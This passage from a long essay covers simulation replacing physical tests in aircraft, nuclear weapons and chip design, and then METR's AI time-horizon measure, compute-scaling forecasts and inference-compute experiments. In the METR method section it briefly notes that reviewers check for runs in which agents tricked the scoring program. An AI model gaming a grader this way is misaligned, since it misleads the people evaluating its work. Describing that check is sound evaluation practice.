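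Preparing a simulation also takes time. Someone has to clean up the drawings, which may contain thousands of surfaces with gaps and overlaps, and build a grid around them. In 2016 this work was still largely manual and often took more effort than solving the equations. AI that could do it reliably would remove a delay that faster processors have not reduced.

### Asking regulators to accept a calculation

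Aviation authorities require flight tests before an aircraft can carry passengers. Certification by analysis would replace some of these tests with calculations, ground tests and comparisons with earlier aircraft, which would save money and spare pilots some dangerous manoeuvres. By 2016 companies were trying it for small changes to existing aircraft.

Lack of trust holds simulation back as much as inaccuracy does. Wind-tunnel errors have been stable for decades, so engineers know how to correct for them when predicting how the real aircraft will fly. CFD programs change from year to year, so each version has a shorter record. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan argued that engineers should establish how uncertain a simulation is, then compare that uncertainty with the ordinary scatter in flight-test measurements.

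NASA commissioned the *CFD Vision 2030 Study* to forecast what software and hardware such simulations would need. The study, published in 2014, found that computers were improving rapidly, but that CFD could not predict separated flow, which severely limited its accuracy in design. It also called for much better algorithms and for grids to be generated automatically.

The most promising approach today is large-eddy simulation with a simplified model of the air right next to the surface, where the eddies are smallest and a full calculation would need the most computing power. NASA set a goal of predicting an airliner's maximum lift as accurately as certification flights measure it. Its researchers had not yet fully met that goal in 2025, and NASA's planning for certification by analysis extends to 2040.

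Limited computing power is still part of the problem. In 2016 Spalart and Venkatakrishnan thought true exaflop performance, 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, was not close. LineShine now exceeds that speed on Linpack but falls far short of it on HPCG, which is more representative of many engineering simulations.

### How much computing military projects needed

In 1995 the US government had to decide which computers American companies could sell abroad without a special licence. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that controls made sense only if three things were true: some important military work required a powerful computer, a country of concern had everything else it needed to do that work, and governments could control the sale of the computer.

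Their team at Stanford University reviewed about 700 computing applications at the Department of Defense. For some of these, it asked engineers what the least powerful computer that could do the work would be. The answers give rare evidence on whether computing power was the limiting factor, since records of the computers people used show only what they could afford. The table gives the results for four aircraft projects. One Mtops is a million theoretical operations per second, roughly a million FLOP per second.

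| Project | Computer used | Speed in Mtops | Smallest sufficient computer, in Mtops |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | IBM mainframe | 189 | 0.8 |
| A rival design to the B-2 bomber | IBM mainframe | 189 | 189 |
| F-22 fighter | Cray supercomputer | 958 | Probably 189 |
| A candidate for the programme that became the F-35 | Intel parallel computer | 4,864 | No estimate |

On these figures, the F-117A's designers had over 200 times the computing power they needed. The study calls it a myth that the aircraft has flat surfaces because the computers of the time could not handle curves. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built it, gave that explanation in his memoirs, so insiders disagree. The study may also be wrong about which computers were used, because it names the IBM 3090, a mainframe introduced in 1985, four years after the F-117A first flew.

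The F-22 study gives conflicting evidence on whether the design required high-performance computing. It suggests that the older mainframe could probably have done the work and that the Cray was just more economical, because slow runs leave expensive engineers waiting. But it also says that nobody could design such an aircraft without high-performance computing, because lesser machines could not process the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. The first claim may refer to the calculations the team ran and the second to a wider class of machines and tasks, but the study does not reconcile them.

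Computing power rose about 26-fold from the first project in the table to the last, but the aircraft also had to meet harder requirements. The F-117A worked much like a light bomber, while the F-22 had to combine stealth with the agility of an air superiority fighter and evade more kinds of radar. The last programme in the table produced the F-35, which the US Marines declared ready for combat in 2015, 20 years after the study, when an ordinary laptop was far faster than any computer in the table.

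Goodman and colleagues also found that the minimum computing power needed for a fixed job falls over time, as people find better algorithms. Most of the military applications they reviewed needed less than 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and they thought governments could no longer control sales of computers below that level. For a country trying to build stealth aircraft, advanced composite materials were a bigger obstacle than computers. The team had only about three months and interviewed people from only a few of the projects, and it warned that the answers were somewhat subjective.

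The US government relaxed its export controls on computers in January 1996, but its departments disagreed about the reasoning. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the dispute. The Commerce Department argued that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. The Defense Department considered high-performance computing essential to modern warfare and to American technological superiority. When GAO asked Commerce for its research, Commerce cited only the Stanford study.

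Both departments could have been right, because they were answering different questions. A modest computer may be enough to produce a working design, while a much better one helps a country that already has the engineers, materials and test ranges stay ahead. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that export controls were still viable but much weaker. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer easily found military uses for powerful computers, but had increasing trouble finding important ones that a country of concern would pursue effectively and that the controls would seriously delay.

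### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The designers of the first nuclear weapons used mechanical calculators. Goodman and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, designing nuclear weapons did not always require enormous computing power, and that test data was more crucial than powerful computers. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and its laboratories based their computer models partly on the results.

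A 1998 Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, similarly concluded that the value of a better computer to a weapons programme depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. The study predicted that powerful computers would make the greatest difference to China, particularly if a treaty banned all testing. Russia had less to gain because of its long experience of testing.

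The US stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, before anyone had shown that simulation could replace testing. In 1995 it launched a programme to keep the stockpile safe and reliable without testing, partly through a large simulation effort, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The programme's first major supercomputer, ASCI Red, reached about 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second in 1997. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory unveiled El Capitan in November 2024. It cost about $600 million and reached 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, about 1.6 million times as many as ASCI Red.

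El Capitan lets scientists model a weapon's performance and safety in three dimensions at high resolution and estimate how uncertain the results are, according to the laboratory's annual report (LLNL, 2026). Service to America Medals' *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team* cites an NNSA official who said that the agency used to manage about one advanced simulation a month and could now run hundreds a year. With hundreds of runs, scientists can vary their assumptions and see how much the results change, which they can hardly do with 12.

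Physical testing continues in other forms. The laboratory is developing a modified warhead, the W87-1, with new materials and manufacturing processes, and expects to certify it without a nuclear explosion. According to LLNL (2026), it carried out two major experiments without a nuclear explosion in spring 2025, along with several engineering tests, to strengthen confidence in the design. Simulation has replaced nuclear explosive tests with help from other physical tests and the archive.

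It is difficult to judge how well simulation has replaced nuclear weapons testing, because the laboratories never set off a warhead to check the results. An aircraft company, by contrast, eventually flies its aircraft and finds out whether the simulation was right. Weapons scientists base their confidence on partial experiments, old results and the similarity of today's warheads to ones that worked. They may well be right, but the absence of failures is weak evidence when nobody has run the full test.

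The amount of computing needed also depends on how a country chooses to maintain its weapons. Goodman and colleagues noted in 1995 that extensive simulation would need the most powerful computers available, and that other countries could choose simpler safety measures that needed far less computing power.

### Chips that work the first time

Chip design is one of the clearest cases of faster computers helping to create faster ones. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 208 billion. An engineer placing one transistor per second would take about 6,600 years to lay out the Blackwell. Designers instead describe in code what the chip should do. Synthesis programs turn the description into logic gates, and other programs place the gates and route the wires.

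Even so, designers fell behind. In the late 1990s the American industry's roadmap warned that the number of transistors on a chip was growing 58% a year, while the number an engineer could design in a given time was growing only 21%. At those rates, transistors per chip would rise 97-fold in ten years and an engineer's output 6.7-fold, so a company would need 14 times as many engineers to use all the transistors. Companies coped with larger teams, better tools and a great deal of reuse, buying finished blocks or repeating the same block many times across a chip.

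Chip designers also have to check that the design is correct before paying for manufacture. If it is wrong, they must fix it and make the chip again (a "respin"), which for an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars and take several months. They cannot simulate every possible input, because a circuit that combines just two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> of them. Instead, they simulate a selection of cases and use formal verification, including SAT solvers, to prove certain properties for all inputs.

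The longest record of how well this works is a survey of engineers by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells chip-design software. One of its measures is first-silicon success, meaning that the first fabricated version of a chip went into production. SemiWiki reported the results for 2016 and 2022, the latter in *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. The later figures come from Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

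| Survey | First-silicon success | How the survey found participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30% | Industry mailing lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry mailing lists |
| 2024 | 14% | A sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | A sample provider |

The fall between 2022 and 2024 may partly come from a change in recruitment, which Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) describes as a break in direct comparability. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach. In 2026, 320 participants worked on chips of this type, so 5% is about 16 people, and random error is only two or three percentage points. A change in who answered is a more serious possibility, because Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports particularly strong participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators. Participants also skipped some questions unusually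 often in 2024. The decline is probably real, but the drop from 14% to 5% is not an exact measurement of the industry.

Computing still helps, even though verification now takes about half of project time and most projects are late. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that better tools kept first-silicon success within a fairly stable range for most of the past 20 years, while chips became far more complicated. With today's tools, engineers could presumably get a 2007 chip right much more often, but they have used those tools to attempt chips that nobody could have designed in 2007.

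Siemens EDA suggests that the kind of error has changed as well. Every block of a chip may be correct, and the software may start up properly in tests, but the finished product can still fail when software, power management and security features interact under real conditions. Different teams are often responsible for these parts, and they don't write down all their assumptions. More simulation catches such failures only if someone thinks to simulate the combination that causes them. Siemens notes that the survey does not establish a cause.

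Simulation is also much slower than the chip it models. A finished chip may run three billion cycles a second, compared with perhaps a thousand for a detailed simulation of the whole chip and a million for an emulator, which is special hardware that imitates the design. One second of the chip's work would take 35 days in the simulation and 50 minutes in the emulator. The first batch of real chips is therefore by far the fastest way to find faults that appear only after hours of use. Similarly, a wind tunnel costs less than simulation when engineers need thousands of measurements. Some companies may accept a respin, in which they revise the chip and manufacture it again, for this reason. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* found that between 2012 and 2018 fewer designs succeeded at the first attempt and more succeeded at the second, which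 would fit this explanation.

AI has not yet reversed the decline. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI or machine learning beyond trials, mostly to find the causes of errors and write tests, but only 9.0% used it broadly across their verification work. These figures include older machine-learning methods, and teams working on the hardest chips may be the most likely to use AI, so the figures are weak evidence of how much AI helps.

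### When computing replaces a test

Extra computing replaced physical tests most clearly in the design of cruise wings and nacelles. Approximations that needed little computing were accurate there, and Boeing had decades of wind tunnel and flight data to check them against. Each trial shape was also expensive to build, and designers needed to compare many shapes under relatively few conditions. Flaps lack nearly all these advantages, since the approximations are poor and the conditions are numerous. Boeing therefore still spends about a year testing a new wing in the wind tunnel, even with the same computers.

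A simulation can be accurate and still not replace building and testing. Simulations of digital logic reproduce a chip's design almost perfectly, so nobody builds trial versions of each circuit any more. But a chip can face so many situations that no company can simulate more than a tiny share of them, and testing the first chips still uncovers mistakes.

Whether simulation shortens a project depends largely on whether the goal stays fixed. The weapons laboratories have to keep existing types of warhead working, so they can use a million times more computing to understand much the same objects. But a new fighter has to beat newer radars, and a new chip has to outperform last year's. In those fields, companies and governments used the extra computing to meet harder requirements, and development took as long as before or longer, even though computing transformed the work.

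Growth in computing power is a good explanation of what became possible, since today's chips and three-dimensional weapon simulations could not exist without it. But the work often stayed hard after computing had become cheap enough. Designing the F-117A took little computing, and the US weapons programme needed test data that no computer could supply. Methods mattered throughout, from the approximations in TRANAIR to the synthesis programs that let an engineer design millions of gates.

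Test data may be the hardest of these inputs to replace, because engineers can trust a simulation only near cases already tested. Nearly all airliners of the past 60 years have been tubes with swept wings and engines hanging underneath, so designers could use test data from earlier airliners. That data would help much less with an airliner that merges the wing and body into one shape. Its designers could simulate thousands of versions, but they would probably have to go back to testing more of them in a wind tunnel.

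## Training compute and the length of task an AI can finish

Even a good simulation needs someone to set it up, choose the cases and interpret the results, and AI models now do some of this work. The usual measure of how much they can do alone is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. The time horizon on software tasks and the compute used to train models have both grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the growth in compute caused the growth in the time horizon. If they are right, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

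### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's set have no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's figure for these tasks.

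An AI agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log<sub>2</sub> t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, a is higher for stronger AIs, and b measures how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so t = 2<sup>a/b</sup>. At the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2<sup>1.39/b</sup>. If b were 0.7, an AI with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about half an hour.

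The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time agents spend on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The parts of a task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

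How long a task takes a human is a fairly good guide to how hard it is for AI. *BRIDGE*, a 2026 paper on predicting human completion times, estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it. On METR's tasks, it found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from two minutes to 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

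### Doubling times and the newest models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023.

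The choice of tasks affects these figures. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The horizons of individual models have become hard to measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this much too low. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks are long enough that the model fails them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were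 unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested a later model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities, though the results looked roughly on trend.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warns in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Earlier in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Anthropic's Fable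 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could distort the trend as well. When METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, the horizons of some recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

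### A theory linking the horizon to compute

Whitfill and colleagues begin with OpenAI because they found the most data on it. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the length of task its models could finish grew at nearly constant and almost equal rates. Research compute includes training runs and experiments but not running models for customers. The team estimated it from OpenAI's spending, partly guessing which chips the company had used and how heavily.

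The theory assumes that the horizon depends only on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% horizon in minutes, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, each operation achieves as much as two did with the old methods. F can be any smooth function.

Algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments that use compute:

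dA/dt = k A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is the rate at which A rises, E is the compute used for experiments, and k is a constant. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up progress more. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms, kE<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. If E grows steadily, this rate settles down. When algorithms improve too fast, A<sup>β</sup> outgrows E<sup>λ</sup> and progress slows, and when they improve too slowly the reverse happens. The balance comes where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, this means that

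g<sub>A</sub> = (λ/β) g<sub>E</sub>

The horizon's own growth rate follows from Y = F(AC):

g<sub>Y</sub> = γ (g<sub>C</sub> + g<sub>A</sub>)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Suppose training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, R = C + E. Then C, E and R all grow at the same rate, and the two results combine into the paper's main equation:

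g<sub>Y</sub> = γ (1 + λ/β) g<sub>R</sub>

The 1 in the brackets represents the effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of the better algorithms that come from more experiments. Because the horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454. A tenfold increase in training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the horizon by 10<sup>0.454</sup>, or 2.8. If λ/β is 0.95, a figure they take from earlier work on OpenAI, a tenfold increase in all research compute multiplies the horizon by 7.7.

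There is a simple reason to expect a power law. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a model in which a task consists of n independent steps and the AI has a small chance ε of failing at each. It completes the task with probability q when (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> = q, so for small ε

n ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

An AI with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the error rate to 0.35%, that length rises to about 197 steps. Errors in language models tend to fall as a power of training compute, so the length of task they can finish would rise as a power of compute too.

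GPT-5's results only partly fit this picture. If every two-hour task were a chain of similar steps, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on nearly all of them, but on about two-thirds it either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Some tasks evidently need a skill that the AI either has or lacks. Agents can also notice and correct their mistakes, so their steps are not independent.

### Testing the theory on two families of models

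If γ is constant, then for models trained with the same algorithms, a log-log plot of horizon against training compute should be a straight line. The team tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. The team measured the Llama models' horizons directly by running them on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. Otherwise, they inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

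One slope was fitted to 30 data points, each pairing a model with a benchmark, with a separate starting level for each model family on each benchmark. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (R²) over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, but the largest models fell below the line.

One explanation is that these models differed in how their training compute was divided between network size and amount of text. For a given amount of compute, one particular balance gives the lowest prediction error. Meta trained its models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same collection of text, so the balance changed with size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same error. The fit improved to 0.949, and a curve that bends downward fit better still, at 0.972.

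This is the best evidence in the paper that compute itself lengthens the horizon, because the methods stayed almost fixed while compute changed. But there are only two families, and the 30 data points repeat the same few models on different benchmarks. Both families date from 2024, when most horizons were only minutes long. If some of the models have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, the measured slope could overstate the effect of compute on longer tasks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

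### If compute slows down

The team forecast the horizon by multiplying the horizon's past growth rate by the ratio of future to past compute growth. For future compute growth, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after that. Under these assumptions, research compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

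An AI that can finish one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, for instance, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. Under the downward-bending curve, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is seven years instead of two.

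Progress in 2026 has already outpaced part of this forecast. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings above the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6. Counting from that model's release in February 2026, one-month tasks would arrive in the spring of 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by about May 2027 if it doubles every four. Even if the model's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, the faster pace would reach a month in late 2027. One-month tasks may therefore arrive before the expected slowdown in compute growth. The slowdown could still delay longer tasks and higher reliability, as the theory predicts, but nobody can check this until compute growth falls.

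### What else could have driven the growth

If two quantities grow exponentially over the same years, the ratio of their growth rates is constant. OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, so a theory that attributes all the progress to people could fit the same trend. Whitfill and colleagues derive the proportional link between compute and the horizon from their assumptions, and the two trends would look the same if those assumptions were false.

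The test on Llama and Qwen supports one part of the link, since it estimates γ with the algorithms held fixed. It provides no evidence about λ/β, the effect of experimental compute on algorithms, on which much of the forecast depends. The paper estimates from the horizon's growth that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. Training compute for leading models has risen about fivefold a year. The table shows how halving compute growth changes the horizon's growth rate under three assumptions about the algorithms. The middle figure comes from the paper's appendix, and the last follows from the fivefold and 3.5-fold rates.

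| Source of better algorithms | Fall in the horizon's growth rate |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% |
| Experimental compute and human researchers, whose numbers keep growing | About 45% |
| Something that does not depend on compute growth | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, and the last figure falls from roughly 35% to 15% across that range. Compute matters in every row because larger training runs help whatever happens to algorithms, but strict proportionality holds only under the first assumption.

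Recent history also casts doubt on the theory, which assumes that the horizon grows at a constant rate. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, which makes growth 75% faster, but the training compute of leading models shows no similar acceleration. Something else probably contributed, such as training models to reason through a problem or letting them use more tokens on each task. Experimental compute may also have grown faster than training compute, which would help reconcile the theory with the faster growth, but companies publish too little to settle this.

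AI may now be speeding up AI research as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the difference. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the estimate.

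Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so additional AI researchers contribute nothing unless they also have more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli makes nearly the opposite simplification, assuming that AI researchers can replace human ones and that a shortage of compute for training or experiments never holds them back. In about half of the paper's simulations, progress then keeps accelerating with no new chips. To offset a halving of compute growth, AI researchers would have to raise algorithmic progress from 3.5-fold to about eightfold a year.

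### From software to physical engineering

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an AI's horizon on some kind of engineering were a hundredth of its horizon on software, its engineering horizon would be 6.6 doublings behind. Catching up would take a little over two years if the horizon doubled every four months, or nearly four years if it doubled every seven.

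Such a gap would close on schedule only if the horizon grew equally fast in both fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that it grows at the same rate even within computing. He compared figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizon between June and October. The ratios are uncertain because they rely on horizons longer than METR's tasks can measure well, and some jobs at a real company may be impossible for anyone. Still, a difference this large is a good reason not to apply METR's numbers directly to ordinary work.

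Laying out the ceiling over the electrical cabinets resembles METR's tasks more than most physical engineering does, because a program can check a layout for collisions. Developers can train a model on thousands of such layouts by rewarding the ones that pass. This kind of training is much harder when success is difficult to define or takes months to confirm, as it does for a new material. Mythos 5 sometimes misread detailed instructions in METR's hardest tasks, and such mistakes would hurt its result on the ceiling task, which is graded strictly. In open-ended research, it also made poor choices about what to measure.

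Engineers also need much higher reliability than 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, and would need many more short tasks to measure one. In the simple model of independent steps, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an AI that can finish 12-hour tasks half the time could finish only tasks of about ten minutes 99% of the time. If γ is 0.454, closing that gap with training compute alone would take about 11,000 times as much compute. Testing each part of a design as the agent works would improve its reliability with less compute, provided that the agent has a reliable test.

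Human working time also excludes time spent waiting. An engineer might spend only an hour ordering a 28-day concrete test and reading the result, so by METR's measure this would be a one-hour task.

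## Whether more compute per task produces better designs

In the simple model of independent steps, making an AI reliable on long tasks through training alone would take thousands of times more compute. Users of a trained AI can also spend more inference compute on each task.

An agent can use more compute on a task by reasoning for longer before it answers, by starting again several times and keeping the best result, or by repeatedly simulating and revising a design. For the ceiling above the electrical cabinets, longer reasoning might mean working out every clearance before placing the first pipe. Repeated attempts might produce 20 separate layouts. To revise a layout, the agent would move a few pipes, rerun the collision check and use the result to decide what to change next. Separate attempts can run at the same time on many machines, but each revision has to wait for the previous simulation.

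### Why repeated attempts need an evaluator

If each attempt has an independent probability p of producing a good design, the probability that at least one of k attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good design, 14 attempts give a 51% chance of at least one good design, and 45 give a 90% chance. But the agent has to submit a single design. If it can't tell which of the 45 are good and picks at random, its chance of success is still 5%.

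Brown and colleagues (2024), quoted by METR (2026), found that the share of problems language models solved in at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Where no program could check the answers, common ways of choosing one, such as majority vote, stopped helping after several hundred attempts. Gains from retrying can also take a very large number of attempts. AlphaCode, a program that solves programming problems, went from solving almost 0% of problems to over 15% with 1,000 attempts, and needed a million to pass 30%.

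Errors in the evaluator also limit the gain from more compute. Suppose one design in 1,000 is good, and a simulator passes every good design but also 1% of the bad ones. Only about 9% of the designs that pass are then good, and making more attempts does not change that share. Raising it requires a better simulator or a physical test.

METR saw a similar problem in *Expenditure horizon* (2026), when it gave agents up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Training times vary a little even when the program stays the same, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will see some improvements that are only luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to make progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, neither was faster than the program the agent had started from.

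### The AI Security Institute's experiment

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much larger token budgets help. They compared three Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, with three OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct and five without. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

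Two of the benchmarks cover software. TerminalBench consists of jobs that an agent does by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro requires changes to real software projects. A third, FrontierMath, contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the most that published tests typically allow. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the average gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget rose.

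| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual maximum, in tokens | Tested maximum, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small because the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, performance had levelled off. Agents gained much more at smaller budgets, where going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it is based on 12 problems, so 11.7 points is equivalent to between one and two problems.

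Agents on SWE-Bench Pro rarely failed for lack of tokens. When they received feedback, they solved the task in 69% of runs, got stuck repeating an answer in 31%, and ran out of tokens in only 0.3%. Most of the failures therefore needed a new idea rather than a larger budget. On TerminalBench, agents ran out of tokens in 13% of runs, so a larger budget could help directly there.

Feedback helped agents keep searching. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16 points when agents knew whether they were right and about 13 when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, so even the 13-point gain was calculated as if someone could recognise a correct answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents usually kept a correct answer once they had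 found it. An engineer who receives 12 different ceiling layouts without a reliable way to check them is worse off than scores based on any correct submission suggest.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, but they did not always use fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones.

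### Diminishing returns or longer tasks?

Agents now use far more tokens than they did a few years ago. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending that cannot keep rising. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025), he used a METR chart to work out what agents cost per hour of the human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. People cost about $120 an hour on both short and long tasks.

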